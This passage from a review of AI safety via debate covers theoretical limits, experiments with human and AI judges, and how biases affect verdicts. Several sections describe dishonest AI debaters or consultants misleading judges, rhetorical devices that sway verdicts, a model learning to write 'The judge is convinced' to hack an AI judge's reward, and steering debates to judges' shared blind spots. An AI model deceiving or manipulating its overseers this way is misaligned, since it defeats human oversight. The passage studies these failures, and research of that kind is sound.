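Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound: no protocol of this kind can do much better. If every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least *ρ* and there are *d* rounds, any method needs on the order of *ρᵈ* answers about what people would judge. For a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, a method that is right 90% of the time needs at least 52 answers. The bound holds even if an honest Bob works with the judge and both can see the whole tree. It counts the human verdicts that Bob predicts as well as those the judge gives, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge gives only one verdict.

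The proof compares a situation in which every final claim that Alice relies on is true with one in which a few are false, just enough to overturn her conclusion. A method limited to a few questions can't cover every set of errors that would do this, so someone can always place the errors in claims that the method rarely checks. It then usually gets the same answers in both situations and returns the same verdict.

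This argument treats human judgement as a black box: the only way to learn a person's verdict on a question is to ask them that question, because it can't be inferred from their answers to others. Earlier theory on debate makes the same assumption. In ordinary computation, a checker can do better by using the program's code, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the "code" of human judgement. A better protocol would need some other assumption, perhaps about how verdicts on different questions are related or about what Alice cannot compute.

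The result largely confirms Barnes and Christiano's 2020 suspicion that judges can trust a large argument only when a random search would find its flaws. It also gives Bob much less to do, because he no longer needs to know which sub-claims are false, only how the conclusion depends on them.

If a random check is enough, the second AI may be unnecessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, describe ways for a judge to question one AI and spot-check its answers, provided that a small share of wrong human verdicts wouldn't change the outcome. They object that debate needs two equally capable AIs, one of which is truthful. Their method requires a complete description of the calculation at the start, whereas in a debate Alice can decide how to split each claim as she goes. It also can't work when the result depends on every human verdict being right, because the judge would have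 to check them all.

### Can real questions be split this way?

A robust argument rests on many pieces of evidence, any one of which could be wrong without changing the conclusion. Scientific reviews and some legal cases may have this form, but a mathematical proof usually doesn't, because one false step can ruin it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that AIs could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and use debate only for less precise sub-claims.

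In the official's problem, the calculations about the pipes form a chain, and an error in the acidity, the temperature or the chemistry could reverse the answer. To pass a sensitivity check, Alice might instead report that 66 of 99 towns with the same treatment had no corrosion. That argument is much more robust, but the official's town may resemble the other 33. The argument therefore fails Li and colleagues' requirement that a person can easily verify that the sub-claims would settle the original claim.

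The pieces of evidence also need to be independent in a way that a judge can recognise. If all 66 favourable papers relied on the same faulty measurements, a person might check one after another and find nothing wrong. Brown-Cohen and Irving list as an open problem whether a person given three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent.

In a reply, Barnes praised the mathematics of prover-estimator debate but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020 because it excludes arguments in which errors accumulate. She also said some knowledge may have no compact and stable argument behind it, such as how to translate a language learned without any translated examples. But she thought debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of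 evidence. Irving agreed with her assessment and said later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem.

Alice must also know the answers to her own sub-claims, and in prover-estimator debate Bob must know roughly what she knows. Irving expects Bob to meet this requirement if both are copies of one model, but thinks Bob could face arguments he can't defend himself against if Alice is a stronger or very different model. The 2026 protocol depends less on Bob's knowledge matching Alice's, since he only has to understand the structure of the argument.

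### Do verdicts on the final claims hold?

UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the conditions for debate to work. The theorems mostly assume good human input by treating the human verdict on a final claim as the truth.

Even rare mistakes matter when a protocol needs many debates. Suppose that people wrongly reject 1% of true final claims, and that their mistakes are independent. Over 293 debates, an honest Alice would then lose at least once about 95% of the time, so a single loss would not show that she had lied. The judge would have to look at how often she loses. If people also wrongly accept 1% of false final claims, a liar whom Bob catches once in 64 debates would lose about 2.5% of the time, compared with 1% for an honest Alice. Telling the two apart reliably would take many more debates.

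The limited direct evidence suggests that people's error rates are much higher than 1%. Ought (2020), a research organisation, split short arguments about film reviews into at most five steps and showed each participant only one. This helped to distinguish true claims from false ones, while people who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers combined the participants' answers.

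Chen and colleagues suggest rewording questions, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. If each person is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Asking more people would not correct mistakes that most people share.

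## Does debate help people who cannot see the evidence?

Even when a debate narrows to one small claim, a person still has to judge that claim. The main experiments with human judges have used a simpler setup, in which people read a whole debate and say which side is right. In the best-known ones, the debaters argue about a story that they have read and the judge has not.

### The hidden-story test

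The questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test that Bowman and colleagues also used. Pang, Parrish and colleagues paid writers to read whole texts, most of them old science fiction stories, and write multiple-choice questions about them. Three to five other people answered each question with unlimited time, and five more had 45 seconds to skim or search the text. A question counts as hard if most of the hurried readers got it wrong. When new readers took as long as they liked, their majority answer was right on 89.1% of the hard questions.

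The debate studies give judges two options for each question, the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. Obscure fiction suits the test because general knowledge doesn't help judges much. In one study, judges began 91% of the debates with between 45% and 55% confidence in each answer.

One question is about "The Cool War", a story in which a Russian spy called Pashkov sells small arms to some Cubans. He tells them that his side favours "any disturbance close to the United States", but later frames them to cover his own operation. The correct answer is that he wanted scapegoats, though it is tempting to answer that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

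### Two studies in which debate failed

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Each writer argued for an assigned answer to a question about a story, using up to 500 characters, and picked one to three short passages from the story as evidence. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question and could look at the whole story. Depending on the condition, they had only the story, the story and the chosen passages, or the story, the passages and both arguments.

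Showing workers the passages improved their accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. Accuracy was 63% to 70% with the story alone, 72% to 74% with the passages, and 68% to 72% with the passages and arguments. The ranges reflect different ways of choosing the wrong option. Of 91 workers who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some of them after finding the arguments misleading.

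The writers had worked independently, so neither argument pointed out mistakes in the other. Parrish and colleagues thought this might explain the result, and added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They used 16 judges, the better half of a group of 32, and gave them five minutes per judgement. Judges who had the story and the passages were right on 74.8% of questions, wrong on 17.5%, and abstained on the rest. Those who also read the arguments and rebuttals were right on 72.2% and wrong on 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant.

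Stronger rewards for abstaining when unsure lowered the share of wrong answers to 13–14%, with or without arguments. Poor writing is unlikely to explain why the arguments didn't help, since the researchers rated a sample of them above 7 out of 10 on average.

### Skilled human debaters

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge could not read the story. Nineteen people, including 12 students from New York University's debate team and six of the researchers, served as both debaters and judges. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted the quotations so the judge knew they were genuine. The judge could ask questions after every round and decided when to stop.

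The researchers compared this with consultancy by a single person, who could write twice as much as each debater so that the judge could get the same amount of text per round. They meant consultancy to represent a bad case of ordinary training on human ratings.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two protocols were equally good, a difference this large would appear by chance about one time in 25 (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The researchers estimated that judges could be right at most about 92.5% of the time, because some questions had disputable answers.

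The statistical evidence is not strong. The researchers introduced consultancy about four months after they began collecting debates, and the mix of participants had changed by then. When they allowed for differences between judges, the p-value rose to 0.0487, just under the usual limit of 0.05. Most judges also had competitive debating experience, so they may have been better than ordinary raters at spotting an evasive argument.

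Judges struggled most with dishonest consultants, who fooled them 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues illustrate this with two sessions about "The Cool War". In the consultancy, the consultant defended the wrong answer by repeatedly quoting Pashkov's remark about the United States. The judge asked what evidence someone on the other side would use. The consultant mentioned the arrest of two Cubans but left out that Pashkov had taken an invoice from them and planted it in a stolen car. After eleven rounds, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence. In the debate, the opposing debater quoted the line about the invoice, and after three rounds the judge was 99% sure of the right answer.

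Debate had no such advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants. Human judges were right in 78% of the AI debates and 80% of the AI consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new material per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when the AI consultant defended a wrong answer (87%) than when it defended a right one (74%), perhaps because its lies were clumsy enough to notice.

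### AI debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a benefit from debate when the debaters were AI models. For every turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a second copy of the model, which could not see the story, picked the one it judged most persuasive. Each debate had three rounds. Debaters could write up to 150 words each per round, and consultants up to 300.

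A program checked each quotation against the story, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and marked it verified or unverified. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* had described a similar tool. The program can catch an invented quotation, but not a genuine one that misleads, such as Pashkov's remark about the United States.

The 21 human judges made 953 judgements about 47 questions. The researchers had selected the judges for how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts, not for their accuracy. The judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In a separate test on 24 other questions, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

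Some judges read a finished transcript, while others could question the AIs between rounds. In both versions, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy (p = 0.001 and p = 0.048). Being able to ask questions made no difference to accuracy in debates. This surprised the researchers, because judges could have used questions to steer the debaters towards the point in doubt. AI judges were right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with no help. These figures are only indirect evidence about people, who were more accurate under every protocol.

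The table shows the results for human judges in all the studies.

| Debaters | Judge's access to the story | Direct answering | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, one turn (2022) | Whole story for 90 seconds | 63–70%, or 72–74% with chosen passages | Not tested | 68–72% |
| Writers, two turns (2022) | Whole story for 5 minutes | 75% with chosen passages | Not tested | 72% |
| Skilled people (2023) | Quotations only | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
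| GPT-4 (2023) | Quotations only | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | Quotations only | 60% | 78% | 88% |

### What changed between failure and success

The later debates were longer, which gave the honest side more chances to answer a lie. Judges in Michael and colleagues' study had stopped after one round in a quarter of the human debates they got wrong. A debater who knows there may always be another round also has more reason to avoid claims the opponent can refute.

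However, results from AI judges cast doubt on the value of extra rounds of debate. Khan and colleagues' AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that its AI judge did equally well with one-turn and two-turn debates.

Better debaters may explain more of the difference between the two studies' results. Julian Michael told Quanta Magazine that Khan and colleagues had made the models "good enough at debating that you could start to see some results". But Khan and colleagues had already seen results in their first trial, which used the same version of GPT-4 as Michael and colleagues and did not select the most persuasive arguments. Human judges in that trial were right in at least 86% of the debates without questions from the judge. The two studies used different prompts, questions and judges,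 so it is hard to say why this version of GPT-4 was more useful in Khan and colleagues' trial.

Checking quotations matters when the debaters are AIs, because weaker models often made quotations up. But a lack of checking cannot explain why the 2022 studies failed. The writers in those studies selected their passages directly from the story, so the judges already had genuine quotations.

Judges' access to the story is probably the most important difference between the 2022 study and the later ones. In 2022, people with the story and a few well-chosen passages could answer about three-quarters of the questions without reading any arguments. In Khan and colleagues' test, people with neither story nor transcript scored 60%, so debate had much more room to improve their answers. The later studies therefore show that debate can help people who would otherwise know almost nothing about the question,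 but not that longer or better debates would have helped the judges in 2022.

### How far judges could trust their own confidence

Michael and colleagues measured calibration by the average gap between the judges' confidence and their accuracy. The gap was 11 percentage points for human debate and 17 for human consultancy. Debate judges were still overconfident when they reported at least 95% confidence, as they were right only 88% of the time.

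The study's scoring rule shows how much such mistakes can cost. A judge's score was

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who reported 50% at the start and asked nothing would score −1. A judge who is 95% sure of an answer loses only 0.07 points if it is right, but 4.3 if it is wrong. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so consultancy judges would have scored better by reporting 50% at the start, even though they were right 74% of the time.

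Khan and colleagues' judges were also better calibrated with debate than with consultancy, but they tended to be underconfident in debates. Their confidence scale stopped at 95%, which may have prevented some of the overconfidence seen in the earlier study. Judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. The other verdicts must have been right about 77% of the time, so an organisation could check those questions more closely.

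Combining the verdicts of several judges also helped correct individual mistakes. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six verdicts on the same question and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy with debate rose to between 95% and 98%.

### Why persuasive debaters led to better verdicts

To find out whether more persuasive debaters help or mislead the judge, Khan and colleagues held a tournament between 20 AI debaters. They varied the model and the number of arguments it could choose from, and used AI judges. They then gave each debater an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess:

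expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

When each chose from 16 arguments, GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5 had −60. The formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win about 76% of their debates.

The models were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. When copies of the same model debated each other, higher-rated models led to more accurate verdicts. In consultancy, however, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

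Khan and colleagues suspect that models already argued well for correct answers because of their earlier training. If so, selecting the most persuasive of several arguments would mainly help a consultant argue for a wrong answer. In a debate, the honest side can use the same method to find better evidence. The stronger debaters tended to use longer, verified quotations and fewer invented ones.

A smaller test with people gave a similar result. Khan and colleagues collected 519 human judgements on debates and consultancies by two weaker AIs, and debate accuracy was lower than in any of their trials with GPT-4 models. But the differences in accuracy did not match the differences in the ratings AI judges gave the debaters. The two weaker debaters produced very similar results even though their ratings were 139 points apart, while the better of them produced lower accuracy than GPT-4-Turbo, which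 was rated only 62 points higher. People and AI judges evidently differ in what persuades them, so a rating from AI judges is a rough guide to the effect on people.

More recent evidence confirms that persuasiveness is a poor sign of truth when nobody argues the other side. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong? (2026)* studied conversations between people and a single AI. When people had little confidence in their own view, the AI was as persuasive for false claims as for true ones. It was less persuasive for false claims only when people were already confident of the truth, and a judge who has not read the story starts without that confidence.

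The link between persuasion and accuracy might also fail if debaters are optimized more strongly to persuade. Choosing the best of 16 arguments is a mild form of this optimization, and later researchers trained models to win debates. Dan Valentine, one of Khan's co-authors, wrote that he would not be surprised if human debaters who knew their judge was an AI found strange strategies that broke the link. He thought this would be weak evidence against debate in general, because current AI judges are much easier to exploit than people.

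### Does debate improve reasoning or find the right quotations?

A debate about a hidden story could help the judge see which interpretation is sound, or it could help only by turning up useful quotations, as Elasky and colleagues suggested. If only the quotations help, we can learn little from these results about a capability gap like the official's.

Michael and colleagues found that judges in human consultancies saw more of the story than judges in human debates (5.8% compared with 3.5%) but were less accurate. The amount of quoted text therefore can't explain debate's benefit. The researchers think a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it, so the judge needs less evidence.

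Debate may still bring out better quotations. A dishonest consultant can fill the transcript with irrelevant lines, but in a debate an opponent will look for the line being hidden. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant; Khan and colleagues found this in 74%. In both studies, the most common problem in debates that judges got wrong was that the honest debater had used the available evidence poorly. In a survey of 16 of Khan and colleagues' judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

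Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving one group a full debate and another group only the quotations the two debaters had chosen. Neither group would see the story. If both groups did equally well, the benefit would come from finding evidence. If the full debate led to better verdicts, the arguments would be helping too.

None of these studies ran that test with people, but Khan and colleagues ran a similar one with AI judges. Verdicts were much more accurate when debaters could only quote than when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. The arguments seem to have made it easier for the dishonest side to mislead the judges. The 2022 studies hint at the same effect in people, since adding arguments to well-chosen passages did not help the judges, although those judges could also consult the story.

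A second comparison can show whether it matters that debaters answer each other. In "double consultancy", the judge reads a separate case for each answer, but neither side responds to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports these results for an AI judge:

| Questions | One consultant | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
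| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Debate was nine points better than a single consultant on both easy and hard questions. On the easy questions, almost all of that gain came from hearing both sides. On the hard ones, hearing both sides accounted for 5.3 points and the chance to respond for the other 3.7. If people behave similarly, much of the ten-point advantage in the human studies may come just from hearing both sides.

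Debate could still be valuable for finding evidence. If the official's question depended on a few lines in thousands of pages of pipe surveys, two opposed AIs might find lines that a single AI would leave out. But the official would need to know that the quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues warn that without a way to verify evidence, a dishonest debater could invent an alternative story and the judge could not tell. They suggest that debates in other fields might need simulations or experimental data instead of quotations.

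Their own early trials also suggest that the hidden text mattered. When AI judges had the same information as the debaters, they were usually less accurate with debate than when they answered alone, and hearing stronger debaters did not help a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues later studied such tasks on a much larger scale.

Judges also rarely have an opinion about a fictional subject such as Pashkov before the debate begins, whereas people outside the laboratory often have one about the question they are judging. Michael and colleagues did not test what happens when judges already believe one of the answers.

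## Do prior beliefs and biases distort the verdict?

People judging real questions often favour an answer before they hear any arguments, and may then give too much weight to whatever supports it. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. An official who believes that water treatments are generally harmless might accept a weak argument that a town's lead pipes won't corrode. Even a judge with no prior opinion may favour the debater who speaks first, or the one who sounds more like an expert.

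### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus. Each judge gave an answer, questioned either two AI debaters or a single AI consultant over three rounds, and then answered again. GPT-4o played all the AI roles and had scientific sources to cite. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions, and the consultant defended the wrong answer in about half of its sessions.

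| Judges' views | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The study's summary presents this gap as the improvement for those judges, but about half of it exists because consultancy made them less accurate. Among sceptics, debate's 4.7-point lead over consultancy was not statistically significant.

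The sceptical judges started out almost as accurate as the mainstream ones. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne germs than surgical masks, which a person with either view of the pandemic could believe. Judges' general opinions therefore gave them little guidance about which claims were true. This makes the experiment a weaker test of mistaken beliefs than the labels "sceptic" and "mainstream" suggest.

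Judges' initial confidence may have mattered more. Debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers that judges initially held with low confidence, but only 33% of those held with strong confidence. Consultancy, which uses a single AI, corrected 54% and 42%, respectively. The differences between the protocols could be due to chance, so these results don't show that debate is better than consultancy at changing a firmly held wrong answer.

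Judges were also overconfident under both protocols. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and a judge who always reported 50% would score 0.25. Debate judges scored 0.231, slightly better than that, while consultancy judges scored 0.335.

AI judges that imitated people with various backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without such a role. Rahman and colleagues used only AI judges for the claims about climate change, so the human results cover only claims about COVID-19.

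### Beliefs that point to the wrong answer

Carro and colleagues chose questions where a mistaken general belief would lead people to a wrong specific answer. One general question was whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The specific question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. People who think such aircraft never existed will probably answer that it only funded research, since there would have been nothing to ban.

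Participants stated their general belief at the start and answered the specific question before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Each person took part in only one session, so earlier debates could not influence them.

| General belief | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61.7% → 70.2% (47 people) | 60.4% → 58.3% (48 people) |
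| Mistaken | 20.0% → 44.4% (45 people) | 37.5% → 34.4% (32 people) |
| All | 41.3% → 57.6% (92 people) | 51.3% → 48.8% (80 people) |

Debate weakened the effect of a mistaken general belief but did not remove it. People who held such a belief improved most, by 24 points, yet they were still wrong more often than right after reading the debate.

The table also shows that the debate group started ten points lower because it had a larger share of people with mistaken beliefs, and because those people did worse on the specific questions than people with mistaken beliefs in the consultancy group. This difference in starting accuracy makes the two changes in accuracy hard to compare. Comparing the final scores isn't reliable either, because chance could easily produce a nine-point gap between groups this small.

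A fairer comparison separates the answers that were right at the start from those that were wrong. The published percentages allow this for all of Carro and colleagues' judges in these two conditions and for Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges.

| Judges and protocol | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 36% | 42% |
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 13% | 43% |
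| Unfamiliar technology, consultancy | 44% | 41% |
| Unfamiliar technology, debate | 11% | 35% |

In both studies, debate corrected about as many wrong answers as consultancy, or slightly fewer, but far fewer debate judges gave up a right answer. If both groups had started at 50% accuracy, the rates from Carro and colleagues' study would put debate judges at about 62% and consultancy judges at about 49%. This estimate is rough because the debate group started with only 38 right answers and abandoned four of them.

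Consultancy did so much harm because nobody contradicted a consultant who defended a falsehood. Judges in the COVID-19 study were easy to persuade. When a consultant disagreed with a judge's first answer, the judge switched 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% if the consultant was wrong. An AI that is usually right would mislead judges less often, so debate would prevent fewer errors.

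Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, average confidence rose from 57% to 73% after a consultancy and from 58% to 68% after a debate. High confidence after a debate was a useful but limited sign that a verdict was right. When judges who later discussed the debate with others were included, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those given with at least 75% confidence. Raising the threshold to 85% left only 28% of the verdicts and hardly improved accuracy.

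Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so these people may have been guessing.

### AI judges of the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges. The results depended heavily on the model and are indirect evidence about people.

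| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, were statistically significant. The debates probably gave most of the larger models little information they didn't already have. People knew much less beforehand, which may explain why they gained more.

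The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold a correct or mistaken general belief. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a correct belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a mistaken one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a mistaken belief instead rose from 4% to 20%. The researchers had told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its mistaken belief may therefore have been following instructions, which makes it a poor stand-in for a stubborn person.

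### When judges already know the AI's answer

A judge may also start out believing that the AI is right. Recchia and colleagues at Modulo Research set out to study this bias. They first looked for signs of it in the transcripts of Bowman and colleagues' experiment, in which people using a chatbot scored higher than either they or the chatbot did alone.

On the exam questions, participants were most accurate when they didn't question the chatbot at all. Conversations averaged 4.5 turns when they ended in a right answer and 5.6 when they ended in a wrong one. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and trusted the chatbot on the rest. That strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the chatbot alone, but it would not catch errors on questions that only the AI can answer. The transcripts aren't enough to confirm this explanation, because harder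 questions would also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern did not appear on the story questions.

In an experiment with 192 people, participants who only questioned the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone (75%). Those who also read an AI-written argument for each option were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

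The main study gave people more time and better sources. It had 106 freelancers answer 48 questions each over several weeks, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For every question they followed the same steps:

1. They estimated the probability that each of two options was right.
2. They read GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were right most of the time but not always, and revised their estimate.
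3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

Half of the participants also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. They were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done at least as well by accepting them without doing any research.

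The guidance may even have done slight harm. Between their first and last estimates, people's odds on the right answer grew about 3.2-fold without the guidance and about 2.7-fold with it. This difference appeared only among the 67 people in the first round of the study, not among the 39 in the second. For the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the research questions suggested in the guidance would lead a layperson towards the right answer.

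Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict it, and one wrote that they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Such reasoning can be sound in a single case. Suppose a judge is 75% sure that an AI is right, and research would expose a wrong answer half the time. If the search finds nothing, the judge should become about 86% sure. If it exposes an error, the judge's confidence should fall to about zero. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall to about 43%. In the study it rose, so people must have taken weak support as confirmation or overestimated how likely they were to find a mistake.

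The research helped somewhat, since people moved towards GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. The study also did not test a full debate, and experts might have searched better. But it applied a demanding standard that most debate experiments do not. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public experiment in which an oversight protocol had given human judges an advantage over open consultancy with a leading model. In the longer version of their paper, they propose showing judges the AI's own answer before testing a protocol, to see whether the protocol still works once the judges are biased.

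### Rhetoric that moves the verdict

Debaters can also exploit biases unrelated to the question. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using four detective stories with known culprits. One AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges saw only the debate, not the story.

For each story, the researchers made an ordinary debate and sixteen altered ones. In each altered debate, one side used one of four devices:

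- **Anchoring** makes use of people's tendency to stick with the first information they receive.
- **Verbosity** makes an argument longer by adding another supporting reason.
- **Fallacies** are errors of logic, such as claiming that there are only two possibilities when there are more.
- **Jargon** replaces plain words with technical or legal ones.

The side with the device was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the researchers could separate the effect of the device from the effect of being right. Across 369 judges, the devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the difference between giving the device to one side and giving it to the other, so moving a device from the honest debater to the liar would raise the liar's chance of winning by about 17 points.

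Estimates for the individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant on its own, because only about a fifth of the judges saw each device. The study therefore shows that this set of devices works, but not which of them a developer should worry about most.

Two features of the design may make the effect look larger than it would be in a live debate. First, the researchers had six AI models judge every altered debate. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the side with the device and none moved away, and they rewrote the rest until they passed. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of devices that had already swayed at least one AI judge, though an AI trained to win would also keep whatever worked. Second, the researchers left the opponent's speeches as they were in the ordinary debate, whereas a live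 opponent might have pointed out the fallacy or translated the jargon.

Recognising the manipulation may help judges resist it. The 88 judges who later identified the side with the device had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so judges who had rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

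Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this gap, because each story was shown in only one order. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may just have been easier. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each debate in both orders.

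Judges who cited physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other judges. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that asks about the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments. They did not test one, and people who focus on physical evidence may be better judges even without a checklist.

The debaters in this experiment used the devices because the researchers told them to. AIs can also learn such behaviour in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model rewarded by an AI judge learned to insert comments such as "The judge is convinced".

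### Why shared errors do not average out

A majority vote among several judges corrects a mistake only if most of them don't make it. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* that mistakes judges share could let a dishonest debater win. Judge hacking means winning verdicts by exploiting a judge's predictable mistakes. A recursive debate splits a claim repeatedly, as in the prime-number example.

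Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time. In one case, that chance is the same on every question, and the judges' errors are independent. In another, the judges share a blind spot. They are right 90% of the time on seven questions out of eight, but only 10% of the time on the eighth, perhaps because the true answer sounds absurd. A majority vote gives very different results in the two cases, even though individual accuracy is the same.

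| Number of judges | No blind spot | Blind spot on one question in eight | Debater always steers to the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| 3 | 90% | 85% | 3% |
| 101 | Almost 100% | 87.5% | Almost 0% |

A majority vote among judges removes random errors, but where most people are wrong, adding judges makes the wrong verdict more likely. The last column shows why this is especially dangerous in a recursive debate. The debaters influence which small claim the judge finally sees, so a dishonest debater can try to lead every debate to a question that people usually get wrong. A test on ordinary questions might not reveal the problem, because questions that most people get wrong may be rare among them.

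A mixed jury could help if its members had different blind spots. In the same example, a jury with one judge who has the blind spot and two who don't would be right about 83% of the time on the dangerous questions. If two of the three judges had the blind spot, the jury would be right 17% of the time. A mixed jury therefore has to be chosen so that most of its members don't share a blind spot, and a debater may look for a mistake that most of them do share.

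In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving of AISI proposes changing the debate instead of the jury. He assumes people are wrong on at most a small share *ε* of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may replace the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to a share *ε* of the total. Alice can win only if her argument survives every such replacement. An argument that depends on one human blind spot would fail, because Bob could replace the mistaken answers.

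It is hard to decide which questions an error rate should cover. People may be wrong on one in a thousand of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could lead them to very unusual questions, most of which they would get wrong. Irving acknowledges that a low error rate on ordinary questions would then offer no protection.

The rule could also defeat honest arguments. A commenter pointed out that the human answers relevant to a particular question may be a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob could replace all of them. In the official's case, Bob might reject whatever people said about lead pipes and stay well within his limit. Another objection was that nobody can measure *ε* without knowing the true answers. The reply suggested estimating *ε* by giving larger teams of experts more time, or raising it until the AI stops making progress on useful work and then lowering it a little.

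### Votes, discussion and mixed juries

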